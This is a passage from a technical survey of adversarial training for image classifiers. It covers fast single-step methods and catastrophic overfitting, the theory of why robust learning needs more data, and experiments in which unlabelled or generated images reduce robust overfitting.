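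Other explanations concern what the network has learned to recognise. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, where a network responds to a trigger pattern hidden in its input. Kurakin and colleagues similarly found that networks can identify the correct label from the pattern FGSM leaves in an image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This loss happens at the same time as the collapse, so it could be a result rather than a cause.

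### Two remedies from 2026

*SORA*, published in June 2026, presents a method of the same name that adjusts the attack's step size during training. Like free training, it takes a pixel gradient from the backward pass that updates the weights. Together with the gradient used for the attack, this shows how the slope of the loss changes between the start and the end of the step. The method is "second-order" because it uses this change in slope as well as the slope itself. It sets the largest permitted step by the rule

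α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

where v is a running measure of how well the two gradients agree, and equals 1 if they are identical. For a budget of 8/255, the upper limit of 2ε is 16 brightness levels, and it applies until v falls below about 0.68. At v = 0.5, the largest step is about 10 levels. The program then draws a separate step for each pixel value between zero and α*, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed size. Because v comes from earlier batches, the method needs no extra passes.

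On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so its adjustments made little difference. They mattered much more on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images. There, SORA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54%, while N-FGSM, a version of fast training with more random noise and no clipping, scored 1.90%. N-FGSM is reliable on CIFAR-10, so success on that data set is weak evidence that a method will avoid collapse elsewhere. The gap was smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA scored 18.56% and N-FGSM scored 15.52%.

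Pan's remedy, from November 2026, changes the weights instead of the attack. Many training programs keep a running average of the network's recent weights, and Pan found that the averaged network stayed robust while the current one collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to those of the collapsed network changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to stop the weights from drifting. After every epoch, Pan's program tests the network with ten-step PGD on 1,000 images kept out of training. If robust accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average.

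Pan combined these resets with a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, this single-step method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of the four runs collapsed, whereas half did without the resets. A multi-step method that also averages its weights reached 50.49%, a lead much smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the single-step method was slightly ahead, at 27.15% against 26.90%. No resets took place there, so this result is due to the loss.

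Pan calculates that four successful runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, so they do not prove that the problem is solved. The reset also has to come at the right moment. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and left the network with 7.94%. Another run lost its robustness on test images while still scoring well on the PGD check, so no reset would have saved it. The resets also do not work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights drift there too.

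### Attacking fewer images, or none

Another way to save time is to use the multi-step attack on fewer images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* attacks a quarter of each batch, favouring images that the network classifies by a narrow margin. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 40.25%, compared with 38.02% when every image was attacked and 30.23% when the quarter was chosen at random. However, the test may have been too weak, because an ordinary network scored 11.55% on it, while Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.00% for theirs with only 20 steps. The paper reports no AutoAttack results that could check this.

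Training time fell by only 22%, much less than the number of passes did. Attacking a quarter of the images with ten steps requires about 3.75 passes per image, counting the clean and altered images used for the weight update, while attacking all of them requires 11. If time were proportional to passes, training would have been almost three times as fast, but it was only 1.3 times as fast.

In August 2026, Johnson and Rim removed the search entirely. Their method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. At each layer, the program takes the difference between the values before and after this replacement and passes it through the remaining layers with the replacement switched off. The result is a direction in which the network's output is especially sensitive. The training loss penalises the network if a shift in that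 direction would change its answer. The method requires only additional forward calculations and no gradient with respect to the pixels.

The extra work per epoch equals about 2.8 PGD steps, which made training 8.7 times as fast as with a 40-step attack. But the method matched 40-step training only for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length, and matched three-step training only up to 2%. These budgets are so small that the method does well mainly against attacks that would do little damage to an ordinary network, which kept 88.40% accuracy under AutoAttack even at 7.5%. Johnson and Rim tested the method only on MNIST and do not claim that it would work on larger images.

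### The gap between the attack found and the worst attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that finding the worst permitted change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Even on the training images, the loss can therefore be low either because the network is robust or because the attack has failed.

Slightly stronger attacks can be misleading too. Pan measured 86% robust accuracy on a collapsed network with three PGD steps, but the network failed against ten. Even fifty steps may be too few. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 fast training methods under the same conditions, with three runs of each. One method, ELLE, averaged 47.19% under fifty-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 points. That spread suggests that one of the three runs had collapsed. If the other two were about equal, the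 collapsed network scored roughly 37% under PGD and 3% under AutoAttack.

Even with many steps and restarts, PGD can miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. Johnson and Rim attacked an ordinary MNIST network with 20 runs of 1,000-step PGD and fooled it on 9.79% of images. With the same budget, AutoAttack fooled it on 28.01%.

A mathematical solver can determine exactly whether any permitted change to an input could fool a very small network. Wong and colleagues trained two MNIST networks, one with fast training and one with PGD, and checked both this way.

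| Training attack | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy proved by the solver |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 97.53% | 96.8% |
| PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% |

PGD missed harmful changes on less than 1% of the images, and the network trained with the weaker attack was just as robust as the other. This is the best evidence that a single step can be enough for training when no collapse occurs. But the calculation used a budget of 0.1, while the networks had been trained for 0.3. The solver would have taken too long at 0.3 or on larger networks, so the size of the gap in those cases is unknown.

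A weak training attack is therefore most dangerous when researchers also use it to evaluate the trained model. Testing with a stronger attack takes little compute. A ten-step attack on 1,000 images takes about 10,000 passes, roughly a tenth of what two-pass training uses in one CIFAR-10 epoch. This test would catch most collapses, though not the one that went unnoticed in Pan's experiments.

### How much of the cost remains

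Pan and Yao's comparison gives the fairest measure of the savings, because every method used the same network, the same data and 100 epochs of training. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 | 1.39 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 | 1.90 |
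| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 | 1.39 |

Two more recent single-step methods, NuAT and LIET, came within half a point of PGD training and took 37% to 42% as long. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, while LIET removes information about the correct label that the network could exploit. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but these methods surpass only PGD training without averaged weights, which scores 44.33%. GradAlign prevents the collapse but takes 80% as long as PGD training, so it loses most of the time saved.

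Results vary more on harder data. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights. LIET nearly matched PGD, at 26.64%, and was slightly more accurate than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan helped to develop both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful. Tuning can also reduce the time saved. *SORA* reports that some earlier methods had no settings that worked on PathMNIST, while others had settings that worked there but did much worse on CIFAR-10. Someone with a new data set may need several trial runs, and two or three are enough to cancel the saving.

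With these methods, training a robust network on images like those in CIFAR-10 takes a few times as much computation as training an ordinary one, instead of eight to eleven times as much, and the network is only slightly less robust than one trained with PGD. However, the versions that need the least computation are also the least robust or the most likely to collapse.

These methods also do not reduce the memory needed to train large networks, and NuAT and GradAlign use more memory than PGD does. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) reduce memory use by updating only about 5% of an already trained network's weights. The program then stores gradients and related data only for those weights. This does not reduce computation, because the attack still runs through the whole network at every step. On one image classifier, updating only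 these weights gave higher robust accuracy than updating all of them.

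## Theory: why robust classifiers need more training data

Attacks that take less computation do not help robustness carry over to new images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its robust accuracy was only 47%, although its clean accuracy was about 87%. They suspected that the training set was too small, and compared the sample complexity (the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy) of ordinary and robust classification. To get exact answers, they studied two artificial kinds of data instead of photographs.

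### The Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, an example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x made up of d numbers that stand in for pixel values:

x = yμ + σz

Here μ is the centre of the +1 class and −μ that of the other class, and z is normally distributed noise, independent in each of the d coordinates. The number σ sets the size of the noise. The centre μ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε.

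The learner has to estimate μ. A simple method is to reverse the sign of every example labelled −1, average all the examples, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1, and σ = 3.7. In any single coordinate, the noise is typically larger than the signal, but across all 3,072 coordinates the signal adds up while most of the noise cancels. The following figures are for new examples of the +1 class, for which a positive score is correct, and the attack has ε = 0.5.

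| Source of the weights | Average score, no attack | Average score under attack | Standard deviation | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 3,072 | about −1,600 | about 810 | about 98% |
| 10 examples | 3,072 | about 1,100 | about 320 | under 0.1% |
| True centre μ | 3,072 | 1,536 | about 205 | under 0.1% |

Training on one example gives almost perfect clean accuracy, but the classifier fails on nearly every attacked input. As in the cat-and-dog example, the attack lowers the score by ε times the total size of the weights. Weights learned from one example have an average size of about 3.1, most of it noise, while the true weights have a size of 1. The noise largely cancels on clean inputs, but all of it adds to the drop in score under attack. Averaging ten examples reduces the average size to about 1.25, which makes the attack too weak to succeed.

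### The theorem and its proof

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this gap exists for every learning method, not only for averaging. If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), one example gives a clean error of at most 1% with high probability. For robust error of at most 1%, averaging works with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, for budgets up to ¼. (For very small budgets, below ¼ · d^(−1/4), one example is again enough.)

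The lower bound assumes that σ equals a constant times d^(1/4) and that μ is itself random, with normally distributed coordinates. Let n be the number of training examples and c another constant. If

n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d

then the expected robust error of any algorithm is at least ½ · (1 − 1/d), or almost 50%. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input does about as well. The bound holds for any type of classifier and any amount of computation.

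The proof runs as follows:

1. Fix the training examples and ask which centres could have produced them. When the examples are few and noisy, the best estimate of μ, called m here, is close to zero in every coordinate, with a typical size of about √n/σ.
2. Given only those examples, a new +1 input is equally likely to fall on any side of m, in a round cloud centred there. A new −1 input falls in an identical cloud centred at −m.
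3. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input. Both clouds are now centred at zero.
4. The two classes look the same to anyone who has only the training examples, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

The largest of the d coordinates of m is about √(2 log d) times the typical one, so the attack succeeds as long as n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), where σ² is proportional to √d by assumption. The attacker uses the same shift for every input of a class and does not need to see the classifier. This is one possible explanation for Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

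### Larger images

An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The square root of the number of values rises from about 55 to 388, so the number of examples sufficient in the Gaussian model rises sevenfold. The proven minimum rises about 4.7 times, because its formula divides by the logarithm of the number of values. Both figures assume the same ε for the two datasets. ImageNet experiments usually use half the ε of CIFAR-10 experiments, which cuts ε² to a quarter and reduces the sevenfold rise to 1.75-fold.

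These ratios are unreliable forecasts for real photographs. The √d in the theorem comes from assuming that the noise grows with the dimension. If σ stayed the same as images got larger, most of the increase would disappear. The model also treats the noise in each coordinate as independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in a large photograph mostly repeat one another.

The theorem establishes how fast the number of examples needed grows, but it can't be used to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need. The model measures ε against a class signal of 1 in each coordinate, and the average cat and the average dog probably differ by far less than that in any one pixel. Entering 8/255 (0.031) without adjusting for this difference would suggest that robustness needs no extra data, because with 3,072 values, one example is enough in the model for budgets up to about 0.034. The lower bound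 is also weak at this dimension. In the example above, it does not rule out that some better method could learn a robust classifier from one example.

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the bound might not hold for real images. The noise could be smaller than the model assumes, or the algorithm could have prior information about the right answer. The lower bound applies to an algorithm that must work for almost any μ, while a convolutional network's design already includes some prior information about images. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found the same limitation throughout the field, where most formal results rely on simple synthetic data with unrealistic assumptions.

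### When the right nonlinearity removes the gap

The second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, uses inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, much like the black and white pixels of MNIST. The two classes have exactly opposite templates, and each coordinate of an input matches its class template with probability ½ + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy. For d = 3,072, setting τ = d^(−1/4) gives a τ of about 0.13, so each coordinate matches the template 63% of the time.

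Linear classifiers have the same difficulty here as in the Gaussian model. When the attack budget is about τ, the number of examples they need grows roughly as √d. But a classifier can first round each coordinate to +1 or −1, according to its sign. An attacker with a budget below 1 can change +1 to 0.2, for example, but rounding restores it to +1. The attack then has no effect, and one training example is enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

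The amount of data needed therefore depends on the family of classifiers as well as on the task. A linear classifier needs more examples because it cannot represent the rounding step. In the Gaussian model, no such step can remove the need for more data, because the lower bound covers every family. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by adding a fixed thresholding layer to their networks. On MNIST, the layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robust accuracy, even though the original network could have learned the same operation. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, it made no significant difference.

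### Guarantees for every distribution

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict the idea that robustness needs more data. They belong to a branch of learning theory that studies how many examples are enough whatever the distribution of the data. That number depends on the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers in d dimensions without a constant term, the VC dimension is d. If some classifier in the family makes no errors, ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by the target error rate.

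*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that robust learning needs no more data than this, up to a constant factor, when some classifier in the family is perfectly robust. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the same result and extends it to families with no perfectly robust classifier. Both results hold for every threat model.

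These guarantees are compatible with the Gaussian theorem because they concern the hardest distribution, on which learning even an ordinary linear classifier with 3,072 inputs takes thousands of examples. Gaussian data are much easier to learn from. One example is enough for clean accuracy and a multiple of √d for robust accuracy, both below the worst case. Robustness can therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed on an easy distribution without increasing the maximum over all distributions.

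Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the method behind the new guarantees draws many random subsets of the training examples, finds the classifier with the lowest robust error on each, and takes a majority vote. Training a single classifier this way can fail no matter how much data there is, even for some families with a VC dimension of 1. Voting avoids the failure but adds computation. Montasser shows that for some families with VC dimension V, any method built from such training runs needs at least 2^(V+1) − 1 of them, which is 2,047 for V = 10. For linear classifiers, a number of runs proportional to V is enough.

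The guarantee is currently of little practical use for deep networks. It assumes that each run finds the exact minimum of the robust error, which PGD training only approximates. The VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters is also far larger than the number of training images in CIFAR-10 (50,000), so the formula gives no useful bound.

Requiring less robustness can also reduce the need for data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs families of classifiers for which learning to resist most permitted changes, instead of all of them, takes no more examples than ordinary learning. The share of changes that still fool the classifier can be very small, but a determined attacker would search for them.

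### When more data widens the gap in clean accuracy

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* that more training data can widen the gap in clean test loss between adversarially and ordinarily trained classifiers. Their proof covers linear classifiers on Gaussian data, with a limit on the size of each weight. The loss is the negative of the score for the correct label.

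In this setting, ordinary training gives every weight its maximum size, with the sign of the signal measured in the training data. Robust training does the same wherever the measured signal is larger than ε. Where it is smaller, the attacker could reverse it, so the best weight is zero. The outcome depends on how ε compares with the true signal per coordinate, μ₀:

- If ε is smaller than μ₀, the gap first widens and then closes. With very few examples, noise makes most measured signals large, and both methods choose nearly the same weights. As the measurements improve, more of the useful ones fall between 0 and ε, and robust training discards them. With enough data almost all of them settle above ε. For μ₀ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9, the gap widens for at least the first 18 examples.
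- If ε is larger than μ₀, the gap widens with every additional example and never closes, because robust training eventually discards every coordinate.

An attacker with ε above μ₀ can push the centre of each class past the midpoint between the two classes. No classifier can then be robust on typical inputs, so permanent widening occurs only where the threat model is unreasonable for the data. The temporary widening is more relevant to practice, though it concerns loss rather than accuracy. A classifier that ignores half the coordinates has lower scores but may still give the right answer almost every time. The result does not conflict with that of Schmidt and colleagues, who measured robust error.

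### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With too little data, adversarial training can even make a classifier less robust than ordinary training would. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) prove this for data whose first coordinate is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and whose remaining d − 1 coordinates are pure noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the correct label never changes. The classifier is linear and separates the training examples by the widest possible margin. If there are fewer than d − 1 training examples, its robust error rises as the perturbations allowed in training get larger.

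Suppose that r/2 is 6, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 50 training examples with 1,000 coordinates each. With an attack budget of 4.5, their formula gives a robust error of roughly 2% after ordinary training and 31% after adversarial training. During adversarial training, the attack reduces the signal in every example from 6 to 1.5. With so few examples in 1,000 dimensions, the classifier can also separate them by chance differences in their noise. When the signal is weaker, the widest margin relies more on this noise, which doesn't help classify new examples.

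Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect with photographs of birds pasted onto different backgrounds. Their attacks darkened, brightened or blurred only the bird. With 20 training images, robust error rose as they increased the perturbation budget used in training. With 50 images, adversarial training against motion blur helped.

The effect seems to require attacks that directly target the object to be recognised. When Clarysse and colleagues used ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training improved robust accuracy even with few examples. Their result is therefore a reason for caution when the data set is small and the attack makes visible changes, such as shadows, blur or stickers. It is not evidence against PGD training with a budget of 8/255.

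### How large the network has to be

Extra data help only if the network can represent a robust classifier. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) show that if examples of different classes are far enough apart, a network with about N × d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can robustly classify N training examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, this is about 154 million parameters. To classify new examples robustly, however, the number of parameters needed may grow exponentially with d, even if a linear boundary separates the clean data perfectly.

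Their proof constructs a data set whose points form a grid, spaced 0.2 apart, with five positions along every axis except the last. Each point has an arbitrary label, and its last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other. A linear classifier needs only that last coordinate. But an attacker can move any point across ½ with a tiny change, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the other coordinates. Since the labels are arbitrary, it must in effect memorise them all. With 20 coordinates there are 5¹⁹ points, or about 19 trillion.

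The theorem assumes that no part of the data is heavily under-represented. It applies to any family of classifiers whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, which includes standard networks. It proves only that such data sets exist, and photographs may not resemble them, since the labels of real images are far from arbitrary. If the data lie on a surface with k dimensions, the required network size is exponential in roughly k instead of d, and Li and colleagues cite an estimate that k is about 10 for MNIST. They conjecture that limited network capacity explains the low robust accuracy on real test images, but the proof does not establish this.

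Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, arrive at a much smaller requirement by studying smoothness. They use the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a function's output per unit of Euclidean change in its input. A function with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change its answer abruptly. For p parameters and n training examples, they prove that any function that fits the data closely has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

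√(nd/p)

ignoring constants and logarithms. A network with as many parameters as examples can have a constant no lower than √d, and bringing it down to about 1 takes nd parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is again about 154 million. With a hundredth of that number, the constant would be at least 10.

In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension and L is the function's Lipschitz constant. A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them can fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². Doubling the training set therefore doubles the number of parameters needed for the same smoothness.

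The proof assumes that the function depends smoothly on parameters of moderate size, that the labels contain some noise that the function fits, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions are nearly constant on them. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows more extreme inputs. The same bound holds as long as the network is not too large for its data. Beyond that size, the guaranteed bound drops to about n√d/p, which would require only n√d parameters for a smooth fit. For CIFAR-10, weakening the assumption about the inputs in this way lowers the required number of parameters from 154 million to under 3 million.

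Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Using an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of 784, they predicted that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, they predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. The comparison is loose because the law concerns Euclidean smoothness and accuracy on training data, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks.

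Even where the law applies, it gives only a minimum size, and a network that meets this minimum may still not be robust. Peter cites work on one simple type of network, in which only the last layer is trained. This type remains sensitive to small changes in its input no matter how many parameters it has.

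## Experiments with larger training sets

The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues concerns artificial data, but CIFAR-10 also appears to be too small. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images rises and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this pattern robust overfitting. In later experiments, it disappeared once the training set was about ten times as large.

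### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout training. They lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network correctly classified 56.8% of test images under a ten-step PGD attack, but by the end of training it classified only 48.6% correctly. In ordinary training, running longer rarely reduces test accuracy like this, so researchers usually train for as long as they can.

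Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network still resists strong attacks on its training images, but its resistance to attacks on new images declines as training continues. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three other data sets. On ImageNet, they continued training robust networks that others had published, and robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the decline more gradual but did not prevent it.

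The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch when it was most robust. It worked as well as several years of refinements to adversarial training. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy, well above what PGD training was thought to achieve. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, so the published figure depended on stopping early. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same network design under the same attack. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing networks saved at their peak with a PGD-trained network that was trained well past its peak.

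Picking the best epoch by its test score gives the method a slight unfair advantage. Rice and colleagues therefore held back 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch on the test set.

They also tried common methods for reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images. At the end of training, none of these did as well as early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only additional images clearly helped. With 500,000 more, robust accuracy reached 59.8% at the best epoch, but it fluctuated so much late in training that the average over the last five epochs was 52.9%.

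### Unlabelled photographs

Those 500,000 images came from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They reasoned that robustness mostly requires a network to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an image, and that learning to do so should not require knowing the right answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images.
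2. Use it to label the additional images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

The labels from step 2 are sometimes wrong, but in the Gaussian model this does little harm. Even if a third of the labels are wrong, the correct ones outweigh them when the learner averages the examples, so the average still points roughly towards the true centre of the class, and the noise cancels as the number of examples grows. Carmon and colleagues proved that the learner needs only as many labelled examples as it would for clean accuracy. The rest can be unlabelled, and the number required grows at the same rate as in the fully labelled case. Irrelevant examples do more harm: if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to the task, the guarantee requires four times as many in total.

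The experiment took its additional images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of small pictures from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. A classifier picked the 50,000 most suitable images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. Robust accuracy under the strongest attack tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the additional images. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the additional images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

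A second experiment measured how much of the benefit of extra data comes from the images and how much from their labels. The Street View House Numbers data set (SVHN) has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 additional ones, all labelled. With a budget of 4/255, training on the main set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the other images without their labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their labels raised it to 86.4%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the images, which makes the need for data easier to meet because unlabelled photographs are much easier to collect than labelled ones.

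The extra images still have to be relevant to the task. The first 100,000 additional CIFAR-10 images gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that differences in tuning make the trend hard to judge. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a gain of 1.83 points from increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000. It also notes that lower-ranked images are less likely to show any of the ten classes. CIFAR-10 is an unusually favourable case because researchers could search its parent collection of 80 million closely related images, and few other tasks have such a collection.

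### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. By the end of 2020, the best CIFAR-10 networks had 65.87% robust accuracy with the additional photographs and 57.14% without them. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) tried to close this gap without outside images. They trained an image generator on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, used it to produce new images, labelled these with an ordinary classifier, and trained on the original and generated images together.

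A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no information about cats or aeroplanes beyond that dataset, but it can produce plausible images that lie between and around the known ones. Adversarial training then constrains the network on a small box of inputs around each new image. Common ways of altering photographs add less because the results stay so close to the originals. Gowal and colleagues checked this by finding each new image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other new images. For blends of two photographs, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For images from a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, it was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often.

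Even blurry, unrecognisable images, which Gowal and colleagues drew from a normal distribution fitted to each class, added 0.93 points of robust accuracy. One million images from the diffusion model raised a medium-sized network's robust accuracy from about 54.4% to 60.73%. With 100 million images and a larger network, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, slightly better than the earlier record with real photographs. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), only one of three generators, again a diffusion model, produced images that prevented robust overfitting.

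Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same recipe but used a newer diffusion model. They also varied the number of generated images while holding training fixed at 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, which makes their experiment the clearest test of the effect of data alone. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last epochs.

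| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

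With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting disappeared and early stopping no longer helped. This is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes robust overfitting, because little else about the training changed.

Increasing the number of generated images from 500,000 to 50 million added less than 2 percentage points to robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to use more data. Training was also too short to use most of the 50 million images, because 400 epochs draw only 20 million. When the researchers used a pool of 20 million generated images and increased training from 400 to 2,400 epochs, robust accuracy rose from 63.84% to 67.30%. Additional images therefore help most when training is also longer. The best run used a larger network, 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy with 93.25% clean accuracy.

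Image quality had a smaller effect than one might expect. Researchers usually measure it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. One million generated images gave 57.78% robust accuracy when their FID was 35.54 and 63.35% when it was 1.82. Even the poorer set did better than no generated images. A lower FID does not always mean higher robust accuracy, however. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, a generator with a lower FID than the diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15) gave lower robust accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%), possibly because it had partly memorised the training set.

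The gains were much smaller on harder data. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained 0.86 points from generated images. On Tiny-ImageNet, one million images from a generator trained on that data set alone raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. That generator had learned from many photographs outside Tiny-ImageNet, so most of the larger gain probably came indirectly from real images. Generating images can make up for the shortage of data on CIFAR-10, but there is little evidence that it works as well on other data sets.

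### A scaling law for adversarial training

By 2023, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was rising as network size, data and computation increased together. Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They used eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The training images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65, in sets of 5 million to 100 million, and nearly every image was used only once. They trained more than 230 combinations of network and data set, each with ten-step attacks and the TRADES loss.

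They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images. With their fitted values, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data set grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise the floor and reduce the part of the loss that more data can remove, so training on them stops paying off sooner. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

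Applying both formulas to four cases, with rounded constants, gives the following results:

| Case | Network term | Data term | Floor | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | about 74% |
| Ten times as many of both | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.56 | about 78% |
| Unlimited network and data, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | about 84% |
| Unlimited network and data, perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | about 90% |

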